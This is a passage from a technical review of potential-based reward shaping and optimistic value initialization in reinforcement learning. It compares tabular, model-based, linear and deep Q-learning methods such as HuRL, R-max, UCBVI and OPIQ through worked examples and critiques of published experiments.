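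reward: r + (1 − λ)γΦ(s′)

discount factor: λγ

The target of a Q-learner becomes

r + γ[(1 − λ)Φ(s′) + λ max Q(s′,a′)]

so the value of the next state is a weighted average of the designer's guess and the learner's own estimate. With λ = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning. With λ = 0 the learner does not bootstrap at all, and each state becomes a separate choice among actions with immediate payoffs. HuRL starts with a low λ and raises it toward 1 as the learner gains experience.

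On the chain of three states with potentials of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, λ = 0 already gives the right policy. In s1, for example, the target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for going right and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for staying. A shorter horizon also corrects bad starting values faster. In the last section, the first update removed a fraction α(1 − γ) of the gap between a uniform starting value and the value of wandering forever. With HuRL the fraction is α(1 − λγ), which is about six times as large when γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95.

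Cheng and colleagues show that HuRL's rewards differ from the shaped rewards r + F only by a potential-based term for the discount factor λγ. By Wiewiora's theorem, a tabular learner that receives the usual r + F but discounts by λγ in its updates therefore matches a HuRL learner whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ. Using different discount factors in F and in the update was an error in the earlier section on conditions. Here it is deliberate, but it can still change the optimal policy.

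If the designer of the chain gets the order backwards and chooses 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, staying at the wall in s1 is optimal under HuRL for every λ below about 0.71.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the same risk on a chain of ten states where the best policy always goes right. Halving the discount factor without a potential produces a short-sighted policy. Using that policy's value function as the potential doesn't fix the problem at λ = 0.5, but using a random policy's value function does. The random policy earns even less from the start state, but its value function works because it rises and falls along the chain in the same way as V\*.

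They also bound the loss. If Φ, after adding some constant, is within ε of V\* in every state, the loss from solving the altered problem instead of the original one is at most

ε(1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)²

For γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the bound is about 30ε. It is loose for λ near 1, because at λ = 1 it equals ε while the true loss is zero.

A potential can be far from V\* and still be safe. Cheng and colleagues call a potential improvable if, in every state, some action has an expected r + γΦ(s′) of at least Φ(s). The value function of any policy is improvable. An improvable potential is never above V\*, but not every potential below V\* is improvable. The reversed potentials are below V\* in all three states of the chain, but they fail the test in s1, where the learner gets stuck. The best action there gives only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is less than Φ(s1).

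In tests on simulated robots, Cheng and colleagues added HuRL to soft actor-critic (SAC), a deep reinforcement learning method. On a reaching task with sparse rewards, SAC struggled with and without shaping, while HuRL quickly reached the best performance. HuRL also learned faster on four tasks with denser rewards, though the gain was minor on one, and on another HuRL may have settled on a worse policy. Shaping made SAC perform worse, which Cheng and colleagues attribute partly to the changed scale of the rewards, to which SAC is sensitive.

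The comparison favors HuRL somewhat, because its λ schedule was tuned on each task, while shaped SAC used settings tuned without shaping. A separate test on a hopping robot is better evidence that the shorter horizon matters. With the same potential, raising a constant λ above 0.98 made performance worse.

### Learners that explore at random

*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) uses a quantity called the myopic exploration gap to measure how well ε-greedy exploration works. The gap is the difference in return between a better policy and the current greedy one, divided by √c. In the tabular case, c is the largest factor by which either policy visits some state-action pair more often than the exploring learner does. If the better policy depends on pairs that the learner rarely reaches, c is large and the gap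 is small. The number of episodes the learner may need grows as 1 over the square of the gap.

Potential-based shaping doesn't change this gap in tabular tasks. It shifts every policy's return from the start state by the same amount, and the visit frequencies don't depend on rewards. Yet shaping often helps ε-greedy learners in practice, and Dann and colleagues explain why with an example.

The task is a binary tree in which the learner makes one choice per level and only one leaf gives a reward of 1. The potential is 1 for every state below the root on the path to that leaf and 0 elsewhere. Dann and colleagues write the potential with the opposite sign. Shaping with this potential adds a reward of 1 for the correct first choice and a penalty of 1 for leaving the path later.

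If all Q-values start at 0, the learner soon finds the correct first choice and then learns from each deviation that it was a mistake. It needs on the order of H/ε episodes, where H is the number of levels. If the Q-values start at −1, a deviation gives an estimate of −1, which is no worse than the starting value of the correct action. The learner then has no preference along the path and has to find the leaf by chance, which takes about 2^(H−2) episodes (the paper prints the inverse of this number). For H = 20 and ε = 0.1, learning takes on the order of 200 episodes in the first case and 260,000 in the second.

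By the equivalence, the initialized learner L′ starts with the optimal value of 1 on the path when Q₀ = 0, but with 0, which is too low, when Q₀ = −1.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* cites Dann and colleagues for the claim that shaping does not directly affect the efficiency of ε-greedy learning, which depends instead on how optimistic the starting values are compared with the potential. This is a fair account of the original. Shaping can still shorten learning, because it changes what a zero in the table means. If the designer keeps the table of zeros but removes the shaping rewards, no estimate changes until the learner first reaches the leaf, and learning takes exponential time again.

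Dann and colleagues' general bounds don't cover this effect. The bounds apply to an algorithm that refits its Q-function to all past data before each episode and doesn't specify the values of untried actions. Dann and colleagues leave an analysis with explicit starting values to future work.

Extra rewards that are not potential-based can increase the gap itself. If the tree gives a reward of 1/H for every correct choice, a learner that leaves the path one step later immediately gets more reward. For H = 20 and ε = 0.1, the gap rises from about 4 × 10⁻¹³, for a policy that chooses wrongly at every level of the path, to at least 0.01. However, such rewards are not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. In another of the paper's examples, small rewards along a false trail lead the learner into a corner, and it then needs exponentially many episodes to find the goal.

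### Bonuses and caps for a Q-learner

Q-UCB is a Q-learner that explores systematically. It adds to each target a bonus that shrinks as 1/√t, where t is the number of times it has tried the action. When rewards are between 0 and 1 and episodes last H steps, its Q-values start at H, the highest possible return, and it caps its state-value estimates at H.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* changes several of these parts at once. Its learner receives shaped rewards and starts from zero, which is equivalent to starting from Φ without shaping. It also caps the value of each state at Φ(s) and multiplies the bonus by Φ_max/H, where Φ_max is the largest potential. The analysis requires Φ to be admissible, meaning that it is never below V\*, and to be at most H in every state.

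The new cap is looser than it needs to be. In the shaped task, the optimal value of s is V\*(s) − Φ(s). If Φ is admissible, this is never above zero, so the learner could cap its values at zero. A cap of Φ(s) on the shaped values corresponds to a cap of 2Φ(s) on the original ones.

The paper computes its potentials from recordings of other agents, who may have reacted to things the learner cannot see. In its grid worlds, for example, the recorded agents observe the wind and cross a dangerous passage only when there is no wind, so their recorded returns make the passage look safe. To get an upper bound on V\*, the method assumes the best possible reward and next state for the share of cases in which the recorded agents chose a different action. With several recordings, it uses the lowest of the resulting bounds.

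Its bound on regret, the total return lost compared with an optimal policy, has a factor of H⁵ instead of H⁶ for state-action pairs that the potential helps to rule out, but still has H⁶ for all other pairs. In the experiments, the upper bounds led to the best action in 70% to 90% of states, depending on the grid. Potentials from averaged recorded values did so in 24% to 74% of states, and Q-UCB without shaping in at most 3%.

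The comparison between potentials is informative because the learners are otherwise the same. The comparison with unshaped Q-UCB does not isolate the effect of shaping, because the starting values, bonuses and caps also differ. Unshaped Q-UCB also assumes that rewards are between 0 and 1, but these grids subtract 0.1 for each step. The paper acknowledges that this puts unshaped Q-UCB at a disadvantage.

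Advice can also be a guess of Q\*(s,a) for each action, which the learner uses to decide what to try first. Golowich and Moitra (2022), in *Can Q-learning Be Improved with Advice?*, show that under a fairly weak condition on the guesses, the regret bound depends mainly on the number of state-action pairs where the guess is badly wrong, rather than the number of all pairs. Like the caps and bonuses above, this requires an algorithm designed to use the advice.

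### Learners that build a model

A model-based learner estimates the task's rewards and transition probabilities, then solves the estimated task for its Q-values. The solution does not depend on the initial Q-values. With a complete model, shaping the rewards changes the solution from Q to Q − Φ, which leaves the best actions the same. An initial guess about the values can therefore only matter where the model is still uncertain.

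R-max, an algorithm of this type, treats a state-action pair as unknown until it has tried the pair a set number of times. It assumes that every unknown pair leads to the highest return possible anywhere in the task. *Potential-based Shaping in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov, 2008) replaces this uniform value with the potential of the state. In a shaped model, this means giving every unknown pair a value of zero.

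Suppose the three-state chain continues for 100 more states to the left of s1, away from the goal, and the learner treats a state-action pair as known after trying it once. Rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.9, so R-max gives unknown pairs a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The goal is worth only 0.81 from s1, so the learner explores all 100 extra states before it settles on going right. With Φ = V\*, it enters an extra state only when it breaks a tie by going left, and it visits two of them on average.

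The potential must be admissible here, or the learner may never try the best action. Suppose that going left from s1 instead ends the episode with a reward of 0.3, and that Φ(s1) = 0.2. If R-max tries left first, it compares a known 0.3 for left with an assumed 0.2 for right and goes left forever. An ε-greedy Q-learner would eventually correct the mistake by trying right at random.

This seems to conflict with HuRL, which does best with potentials that are never too high. Cheng and colleagues note the contrast. The two methods differ because R-max replaces an overestimate with real data once it has tried the actions concerned, whereas HuRL keeps adding the potential to the reward after every visit. As long as λ is below 1, an overestimated state in HuRL therefore keeps attracting the learner.

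### A limit of a factor of two

UCRL2 is another model-based algorithm that explores optimistically. It picks the most favorable model that fits its data and follows the best policy for that model. It is designed to earn a high average reward per move, without discounting. The original bound on its regret grows with the diameter of the task, which is the time needed to travel between the two states that are farthest apart.

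Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, replace the diameter with a measure that takes rewards into account. If r_max is the highest possible reward, each move costs r_max − r. Let c(s,s′) be the lowest expected total cost of getting from s to s′. The maximum expected hitting cost κ is the largest c(s,s′) over all pairs of states. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T moves is at most

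34 max(1, κ) S √(AT log(T/δ))

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions.

Shaping changes κ, but Dai and Walter prove that in a large class of tasks it does so by at most a factor of two. A short calculation shows where the two comes from. Without discounting, the shaping rewards on the way from s to s′ sum to Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so the cost of the trip becomes

c(s,s′) + Φ(s) − Φ(s′)

The cost of the return trip changes by the opposite amount, so the round trip costs the same as before. If the outward trip has the highest cost in the task, κ, then the round trip costs at least κ, and after shaping at least one of the two trips still costs at least κ/2. For example, if the outward trip costs 10 and the return trip 0, a potential can at best make both cost 5. Shaping also cannot more than double κ, because a second potential could then undo the first and cut κ by more than half.

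A good potential can thus at most halve this regret bound when κ is above 1. Dai and Walter also bound the number of moves needed to reach a given accuracy. This second bound grows with κ², so it can fall to about a quarter of its original value. These reductions apply to the bounds, and actual learning times may change by more or less. The result also assumes that the shaped rewards stay between 0 and r_max, which a designer who doesn't know the task's rewards cannot ensure.

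The factor of two is consistent with the exponential savings in the tree, because UCRL2 already explores systematically and so has no exponential learning time for a potential to save.

### Cutting away parts of the task

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, obtain larger savings from a guess by building it into the algorithm. They modify UCBVI, which estimates a model, adds bonuses for rarely tried actions and solves for the best policy before each episode. Their guess Φ may be too low by up to a factor β, meaning that V\*(s) ≤ βΦ(s) in every state, so βΦ is an admissible potential.

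The modified algorithm uses the guess in two places. It scales the exploration bonus to roughly Φ/√N(s,a), where N(s,a) is the number of tries, and it caps the estimated value of each state at βΦ(s). The cap lets the learner dismiss an action if even the optimistic value of the next state is too low:

r + β E[Φ(s′)] < V\*(s)

The learner doesn't know V\*(s), but its optimistic estimate for the best action never falls below it. After a few tries, the estimate for the bad action falls below V\*(s), and the learner stops choosing it. It then also stops visiting all states that it can reach only through such actions. In informal terms, the regret after T episodes is at most of the order of

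B log(T/δ) + R(S′, A, T)

where B depends on the task and the quality of the guess, and R(S′, A, T) is the regret bound of ordinary UCBVI on the set S′ of states that the guess cannot rule out. The second term grows as √T, so for long training the number of remaining states matters most. The full theorem does not separate this neatly into two terms. It also replaces one factor of H, the episode length, with β times the largest value of Φ.

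The extended chain, with discounting added, shows how accurate the guess must be. The optimal value is multiplied by 0.9 for each step to the left. If the guess happens to equal V\*, one step in the wrong direction leads to a capped value of 0.81β times V\*(s), so the learner can dismiss this step immediately only if β is below about 1.23. With a larger β, it has to go farther before the cap makes turning back look better.

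Gupta and colleagues tested the algorithm on small mazes, using guesses with β from 1.2 upward. The version with both the cap and scaled bonuses usually had the lowest regret, followed by the cap alone, scaled bonuses alone, and ordinary UCBVI. The benefit was large in a corridor with the start in the middle and the goal at one end, because the learner could ignore the other half, but much smaller in a corridor with no such half. Guesses with β = 1.2 and 1.5 worked about equally well, while very large values of β hurt performance. Learning β during training worked nearly as well as knowing it in advance, as long as β was moderate.

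These experiments support the algorithm more than shaping. Gupta and colleagues made each guess by multiplying the true V\* by random factors, so the results do not show that a designer could produce such a guess. Despite the paper's title, its algorithm never adds the shaping reward F. The appendix of *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* nevertheless cites Gupta's paper as evidence that some forms of reward shaping speed up model-based learners.

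### Which savings starting values can provide

Initialization alone can save learning time if the algorithm uses the guess only as the value of actions it has not yet explored. The table shows which of the methods above meet this condition.

| Use of the guess | Are starting values enough? | Main requirement | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping a tabular Q-learner | Yes | A suitable level | Exponential time, if the unshaped start is flat or too low |
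| Valuing unknown pairs in R-max | Yes, if they last until the pair is known | Admissible potential | Visits to states that cannot be worth exploring |
| Shaping UCRL2 | No, it keeps no starting table | Rewards stay within their limits | At most half of the regret bound |
| Lowering the discount factor (HuRL) | No | Improvable potential, or λ rising to 1 | Time spent on distant consequences |
| Scaling bonuses and capping values | No | Admissible after scaling by β | Whole regions of the task and excess bonuses |

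Switching from initialization to shaping saves a tabular Q-learner no learning time. To learn faster from the same guess, a designer has to change the discount factor, the bonuses or the caps. Which change to make depends on whether the guess is more likely to be too high or too low. Caps and optimistic exploration work well with guesses that are too high, and a shorter horizon works well with guesses that are low but improvable.

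## Approximate Q-functions: a fixed offset or initial weights

So far the learner has kept a table with a separate Q-value for every state and action. When there are too many states for a table, as with camera images, the learner instead computes Q(s,a) = f(s,a;θ), where f is a weighted sum of features or a neural network, and θ is a limited set of weights shared by all states.

Shaping works as before, since F depends only on the potentials of two states. Initialization is harder because the designer can no longer set each Q-value separately. One option is to add Φ(s) permanently to the output of f, which always matches shaping. The other is to choose initial weights for which f resembles Φ, which matches shaping only in special cases.

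### Why a fixed offset matches shaping

After each move, the learner updates its weights:

θ ← θ + αδ ∇f(s,a;θ)

The gradient ∇f(s,a;θ) is the vector of rates at which f(s,a;θ) changes with each weight. In a table, each entry is a separate weight, so the gradient is 1 for the entry for (s,a) and 0 for all others, which gives the tabular update.

Let L use Q(s,a) = f(s,a;θ) and receive r + F. Let L′ use Q′(s,a) = Φ(s) + f(s,a;θ), receive only r, and start from the same θ as L. Learning changes θ but not Φ, so Φ is a fixed offset. If both learners have the same weights before a move, their TD errors are

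δ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max f(s′,a′;θ) − f(s,a;θ)

δ′ = r + γ max [Φ(s′) + f(s′,a′;θ)] − Φ(s) − f(s,a;θ) = δ

The gradients are also equal, because Φ(s) does not depend on θ. Both learners therefore make the same change to θ, and by induction their weights agree throughout learning. Their Q-values always differ by Φ(s), so any advantage-based policy gives them the same action probabilities. This again requires the potential to be zero wherever the learners do not bootstrap.

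This proof works for any f, including a deep network. It also covers learners that average updates over a batch of stored moves, use momentum, or shrink their weights a little at each step, because these procedures depend only on θ and past errors and gradients. If the learners compute the target from an older copy of the weights, as many deep learners do, L′ must add Φ(s′) to that copy's output too, or its target will be too low by γΦ(s′). If a network squashes its output into a fixed range, L′ must add the potential after the squashing.

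An untrained network's output is usually not zero, so L′ starts from Φ plus random values. These values serve as Q₀, and L also starts from them. A designer who wants L′ to start from exactly Φ can set the last layer's weights to zero in both learners.

The test with recorded experiences is simpler here. Both learners process the same batches, and the programmer checks that their weights agree. Small rounding differences can grow as a network trains, so the first few updates are the most informative.

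### When starting weights are enough

Suppose f is a weighted sum of features, f(s,a;θ) = θ · x(s,a), where x(s,a) is a list of numbers describing the state and action. If some weights θ_Φ satisfy

θ_Φ · x(s,a) = Φ(s)

for every nonterminal state and every action, then Φ is in the span of the features. The designer can drop the offset and add θ_Φ to the starting weights instead. The Q-values are the same at the start, and they stay the same because the gradient is x(s,a) whatever the weights are. In a table every potential is in the span, which is why Wiewiora's theorem needs no such condition.

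On the chain of three states, let x be the position (1, 2 or 3), and suppose each action has its own constant weight and its own weight on x. The potentials 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 equal −0.1 + 0.3x, so starting weights of −0.1 and 0.3 for both actions reproduce them exactly. Without the constant, the closest fit to Φ, called its projection, is 0.257x, which gives 0.257, 0.514 and 0.771. A learner that starts from these values no longer matches L.

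Shrinking the weights during training makes the two methods differ even if Φ is in the span of the features. It pulls the Q-values back toward Φ if Φ is a fixed offset, but toward zero if the learner starts from the weights θ_Φ.

When a Q-function is nonlinear in its weights, its gradient depends on them, so two learners with the same Q-values can learn differently. An example is the network f = uvx, with weights u and v, in a state with x = 1 and a potential of 1. One learner adds the potential to the network's output as a fixed offset and starts from u = 1 and v = 0, so its value is 1 + 0 = 1. The other has no offset and starts from u = 1 and v = 1, so its value is also 1. If the target is 2, both have a TD error of 1. After one update with a learning rate of 0.1, the first learner's v is 0.1 and its value is 1.1, while the second learner's weights are both 1.1 and its value is 1.21. Training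 a network to imitate Φ before learning begins is therefore not equivalent to shaping, even if the imitation is perfect.

Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, show which potentials save the most time when Φ is in the span. They study linear learners that estimate the value of a fixed policy. The average error in the weights splits into separate directions, and each update multiplies the error in a direction by roughly 1 − αλ, where λ depends on the features. With α = 0.1, 100 updates leave 0.003% of the error when λ = 1 and about 90% when λ = 0.01.

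A potential proportional to the true value function reduces the error by the same proportion in every direction and leaves the speed of learning unchanged. A potential that removes the error in the directions where learning is slow can save more time, even if it is far from the true values overall. (The paper's formula for the shaped rewards has the opposite sign from F.) With a constant learning rate, random sampling also keeps the error from staying below a certain level, so even a learner that began with the exact solution would drift away until its error reached that level.

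### Updates that spread to unvisited states

The earlier advice on optimism assumed that a starting value lasts until the learner tries the action. With shared weights, it may not.

Suppose a learner estimates an action's value as w₀ + w₁p, where p is a position, and starts optimistically with w₀ = 10 and w₁ = 0. It visits only p = 0, where the target is 0, and its learning rate is 0.1. At p = 0 the gradient is 1 for w₀ and 0 for w₁, so the first TD error of −10 lowers w₀ to 9 and leaves w₁ unchanged. This also lowers the estimate at the unvisited p = 1 from 10 to 9, and after ten updates that estimate is about 3.5. If the action's true value at p = 1 is 8 and another action with its own weights reliably returns 5 there, a greedy learner will prefer the other action after seven updates and may never learn that the first action is worth 8.

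A fixed offset does not prevent this. With a potential of 10 and both weights at zero, the values are the same after every update, because these features can represent any constant. The same happens to L, because its weights follow the same path. Removing w₀ and keeping the offset would protect the value at p = 1, but the learner could then never correct the value at p = 0.

In general, an update in state s changes the value of the same action in another state u by

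αδ x(s,a) · x(u,a)

In a table, different states share no features, so updating the value in s does not change the value in u. If the features are 0 or 1 and 90% of those active in s are also active in u, the value in u changes by 90% as much as the value in s.

*Autonomous Shaping* (Konidaris and Barto, 2005) describes a way to generalize to new states without this interference. The learner practices on small tasks, learns to predict a state's value from sensor readings, and uses the predictions as a potential in a larger task, where it keeps its values in a table. In a test where the learner moved a rod past obstacles to a target, a single practice task significantly reduced the number of moves it took to reach the target for the first time. The predictions supply values for new states without changing the values of states the learner has already visited, so they cannot stop a convergent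 tabular method from converging, whereas function approximation sometimes can. However, experience within the larger task does not improve the estimates for similar states.

### An offset can change the final policy

A bad potential only delays learning when Q-values are exact, but it can change the final policy when they are approximate, because L′ can represent only functions of the form Φ(s) + f(s,a;θ). If f is linear and Φ is outside the span of its features, the features alone cannot represent any of these functions.

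Least-squares methods show this most clearly because they have no starting weights. Instead of taking small steps, they solve directly for the θ at which the sum of x(s,a)δ over all recorded moves is zero. To evaluate a given policy, L solves this equation with

δ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γθ · x(s′,a′) − θ · x(s,a)

where a′ is the policy's action in s′, and x(s′,a′) is zero if s′ is terminal. If Φ is in the span, we can replace Φ(s) by θ_Φ · x(s,a) and Φ(s′) by θ_Φ · x(s′,a′):

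δ = r + γ(θ + θ_Φ) · x(s′,a′) − (θ + θ_Φ) · x(s,a)

This is the unshaped equation with θ + θ_Φ in place of θ. If it has a single solution, L's weights are the unshaped weights minus θ_Φ, and adding Φ back gives the same Q-values. A potential in the span therefore has no effect on a least-squares learner.

Starting weights also lose their influence on a learner that takes small steps. Bordelon and colleagues give a formula for the weights that a linear TD learner converges to if each update averages over all possible episodes, and the formula does not contain the starting weights. But if the data cannot determine all the weights, the starting weights can still have some effect, especially on the values of states that the data do not cover.

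A potential outside the span can change the solution. Suppose there are two states, rich and poor, and every episode ends after one move. In the rich state, left earns a reward of 10 and right earns 11. In the poor state, left earns 0 and right earns 1. Right is better by 1 in both. The learner has only one weight per action, so its estimates are the same in both states, and the least-squares solution for each weight is the average reward for that action. The designer sets Φ to 10 in the rich state and 0 in the poor one, and the shaping reward is −Φ(s) because every move ends the episode.

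| Action | Tries in the rich state | Tries in the poor state | Average reward | Average shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 1 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Right | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 |

Without shaping, the learner prefers left because most of the recorded left moves came from the rich state, but with shaping it prefers right. L′ gets all four Q-values exactly right, which no choice of starting weights could do. Its features cannot express the difference between the states, so the offset has to supply it.

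A bad potential can instead make the learner prefer the wrong action. Suppose the reward in both states is 0 for left and 1 for right, and the designer wrongly sets Φ to 0 in the rich state and 10 in the poor one. Without shaping, the averages are 0 for left and 1 for right, so the learner correctly prefers right. With shaping, they are −2.5 and −6.5, so it prefers left, and more data in the same proportions would not correct the mistake. Wiewiora suggested that shaping might help an agent with a restricted representation of the state because any function of the state can serve as a potential. The first example supports this, but the second shows that such a potential can also cause a lasting error.

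Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SUAF*, give a formula that measures the effect in larger tasks. Their method learns features from moves recorded without rewards, then uses them to compute an action's advantage for any reward function. The advantage is the action's Q-value minus the average Q-value in that state under a given policy. The method computes the part due to the immediate reward exactly and approximates the delayed part with the k strongest features. The size of the error is

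γ/(1 − γ) × √(Σ σᵢ²βᵢ²)

where the sum is over the discarded features, σᵢ is the strength of feature i, and βᵢ measures how much of the reward function lies along it. Shaping leaves the exact advantages unchanged but alters each βᵢ, so it can raise or lower the error. If Φ is the value function of the given policy, the expected shaped reward for each action equals its advantage. The delayed part is then zero, and the method makes no error even if it discards every feature.

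The usefulness of a fixed offset therefore depends on how easily f can represent the difference between the true values and Φ. Bordelon and colleagues note that any part of the value function that the features cannot express acts as extra noise. An offset removes this noise if it supplies the missing part, but adds to it if it has complicated errors of its own.

Brugnara, Valentini and Micheli (2025), in *Exploiting Symbolic Heuristics for the Synthesis of Domain-Specific Temporal Planning Guidance*, use an offset for this reason. Their task is to find a sequence of timed actions that reaches a goal, and an existing formula estimates how many steps remain. Their network learns a correction to this estimate, which they expect to be a more regular function than the number of steps itself.

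They also use the formula to estimate the value of the last state when a step limit cuts off an episode. A learner with an offset then bootstraps from Φ(s′) alone, treating f as zero there. The matching shaped learner keeps γΦ(s′) in F and leaves out its own bootstrap term. The earlier section on episode ends listed this combination as an error, but it is correct if L′ bootstraps from the potential.

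Even a perfect estimate of the remaining steps can leave a lot to learn, because a discounted value function differs from the number of steps. *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021) points this out and recommends discounting the estimate before using it as a potential. If every step has a reward of −1 and γ = 0.99, a state 100 steps from the goal has a value of about −63. If the potential is minus the number of steps, f has to learn a correction of about 37 there, but only about 0.4 in a state ten steps from the goal. Discounting the estimate makes the potential equal to the value, so both corrections become zero.

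### Optimism without choosing weights

A constant potential is the simplest offset, and it makes optimistic starting values easier to set. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling, 2014) presents a way to start a linear learner optimistically on Atari games without knowing the size of the rewards in advance. The method divides every reward by the absolute value of the first nonzero reward, |r₁|. A starting value of 1 then predicts one reward of that size on the next move.

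Setting all the Q-values to 1 through the weights is awkward. The experiments use 28,672 binary features, which record which of 128 colors appear in each of 14 × 16 screen tiles. Equal weights give every screen the same Q-value only if every screen has the same number of active features. Adding an opposite for each feature, which is 1 when the original is 0, would ensure this. But it would double the number of features and slow most computations, because half of the features would always be active.

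Machado and colleagues instead subtract 1 − γ from each normalized reward:

r/|r₁| + γ − 1

A constant potential of 1 gives a shaping reward of γ − 1, so the zero weights of L match an offset of 1 in L′. The learner does not need |r₁| before the first nonzero reward, because all earlier rewards are zero and stay zero after division.

Ending an episode early would let the learner escape the negative rewards. To prevent this, Machado and colleagues add a termination reward of

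γ^(T−k+1) − 1

for an episode that ends after k steps out of a possible T. This equals the discounted sum of γ − 1 over another T − k + 1 steps. If the learner receives it one step after its last move, the added rewards over an episode sum to γ^(T+1) − 1 whatever k is, so ending early brings no benefit.

This is also exactly potential-based shaping, with a potential of 1 − γ^(T−t+1) at step t and zero after the end. The potential is close to 1 for most of a long episode and falls toward zero near the time limit. If the potential were exactly 1 until the end, the termination reward would be −1.

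Machado and colleagues tested Sarsa with eligibility traces from an ordinary start and an optimistic one, using learning rates of 0.01 and 0.5 and averaging over 30 runs. In *Freeway*, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and earns 1 point per crossing. A learner acting at random rarely gets across because it must repeatedly pick "up" from 18 actions. Optimism sped up learning at both rates and gave the best results at 0.01.

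In *Private Eye*, the player has to travel to the right through several screens, avoid enemies that take away points, and collect rewards of 100 on the way to a much larger one. The optimistic learner was more reckless and took much longer to learn that a state was bad. With the higher learning rate, however, it found larger rewards than ordinary Sarsa ever did. The paper concludes that the method does not hinder performance, but its slow start in *Private Eye* is evidence against this, and two games are too few to show how often optimism helps. Screens in these games share many features, so an update on one screen also lowers the optimistic values of similar screens that the learner has not yet seen.

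## Deep Q-networks: what the experiments show

People who train deep Q-networks (DQNs) rarely choose the starting Q-values. Standard initialization gives outputs near zero, and no single weight controls the value of one state. If a task has no negative rewards, zero is the lowest possible return, so the starting Q-values are pessimistic everywhere.

*Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with a task with one state and two actions. Left earns 0.1 and right earns 1. A greedy learner that starts from zero repeats whichever action it tries first, so half of such learners never try right. In a table, starting both values above 1 would solve the problem. Rashid and colleagues argue that this does not work in a neural network, because the values of untried actions do not stay high. They show this on a simple curve-fitting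 task with ten networks whose outputs start near 3. After training on a few points, the networks gave very different outputs away from those points, so the values there could not be relied on to stay high.

### A bonus outside the network

Their method, OPIQ, leaves the network's starting values alone and adds the optimism separately:

Q⁺(s,a) = Q(s,a) + C / (N(s,a) + 1)^M

Here N(s,a) is the number of times the learner has tried action a in state s, and C and M are positive constants. The learner uses Q⁺ both to choose actions and to compute the value of the next state in its targets, with a separate C for each purpose. In one of the experiments, C = 100 and M = 2 worked best for choosing actions. With these values, the bonus is 100 for an untried action, 25 after one try and 1 after nine.

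The formula is modeled on a tabular algorithm, UCB-H, which starts each Q-value at the highest possible return and overwrites it completely on the first update. This is the same as starting from zero and adding a bonus that disappears after one try. A network cannot overwrite a value in one step, so OPIQ's bonus shrinks gradually. In the tabular case with M ≥ 1, Rashid and colleagues prove a regret bound of the same order as UCB-H's.

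In large tasks the learner rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so OPIQ groups similar states and counts visits to each group. It stores the counts in a table, so visits to one group do not lower the bonus in another. If the groups are too large, some unexplored states get no bonus. If they are too small, the learner keeps exploring states whose values the network could already estimate from similar ones.

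L and L′ still match with OPIQ's bonus, as they do with the count-based bonus in the earlier section on conditions, even though OPIQ's bonus is also used in the targets. A designer can therefore encode knowledge in Φ and use the counts for optimism.

Rashid and colleagues tested OPIQ on three tasks with sparse rewards. The first was a chain of 100 states with a reward of 1 at the far end, a distracting reward of 0.001 near the start, and 109 steps per episode. The second was a maze shown to the learner as a 24-by-24-pixel image, and the third was the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. They compared OPIQ with baselines that included a DQN that adds a novelty bonus to its rewards and two simple forms of optimism. One raises the output bias, the constant that the network's last layer adds to each Q-value. The other, based on Machado and colleagues' method, subtracts a constant from every reward.

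On the chain, OPIQ did best over 20 runs. The DQN with novelty bonuses did not reliably find the far end, but it did much better with an output bias of 1. Learners with a constant subtracted from their rewards never found the far end and settled for the small reward near the start. In the maze, only OPIQ and its variants found the goal, and neither simple form of optimism had much effect. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, OPIQ reliably explored 12 rooms in 12.5 million steps, significantly more than the other methods.

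One comparison in the maze isolates the effect of optimism. A variant of OPIQ that used Q⁺ only to choose actions found the goal, but an otherwise identical DQN that chose actions by Q did not. The size of OPIQ's advantage over the raised bias is less certain, because on the chain Rashid and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings for OPIQ and six for the raised bias, then reported the best of each from the same runs they used to select it.

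### A constant shift is a raised output bias

In *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) take a more favorable view of simple optimism. They argue that in a network, as in a table, adding a constant b to every reward is equivalent to lowering the starting Q-values by b/(1 − γ). A negative b makes the learner explore, and a positive b makes it conservative, so it avoids actions it has little data on.

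The last section showed that starting weights generally do not match a fixed offset in a nonlinear network. A constant offset is an exception. The last layer of an ordinary DQN computes

Q(s,a) = w_a · h(s) + c_a

where h(s) is the output of the earlier layers, w_a is a list of weights for action a, and c_a is its output bias. The gradient is 1 for c_a and h(s) for w_a, and for the earlier layers it depends on w_a but not on c_a. Adding the same number to every c_a before training therefore raises all Q-values by that number and changes none of the gradients. A DQN with raised output biases thus matches one with a constant fixed offset, and so also a shaped learner with a constant potential. The equivalence that Sun and colleagues propose is exact, apart from moves that end an episode and learners that shrink their output biases during training.

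The two simple forms of optimism in Rashid and colleagues' experiments, subtracting a constant from every reward and raising the output bias, are therefore the same method at different levels. They used γ = 0.99, so subtracting 0.1, 1 or 10 from every reward has the same effect as raising the output bias by 10, 100 or 1,000. But the output biases they tried were 0.1, 1 and 10. The best of these, 1, corresponds to subtracting 0.01, which they did not try. Reward subtraction may have failed on the chain only because its starting values were too high.

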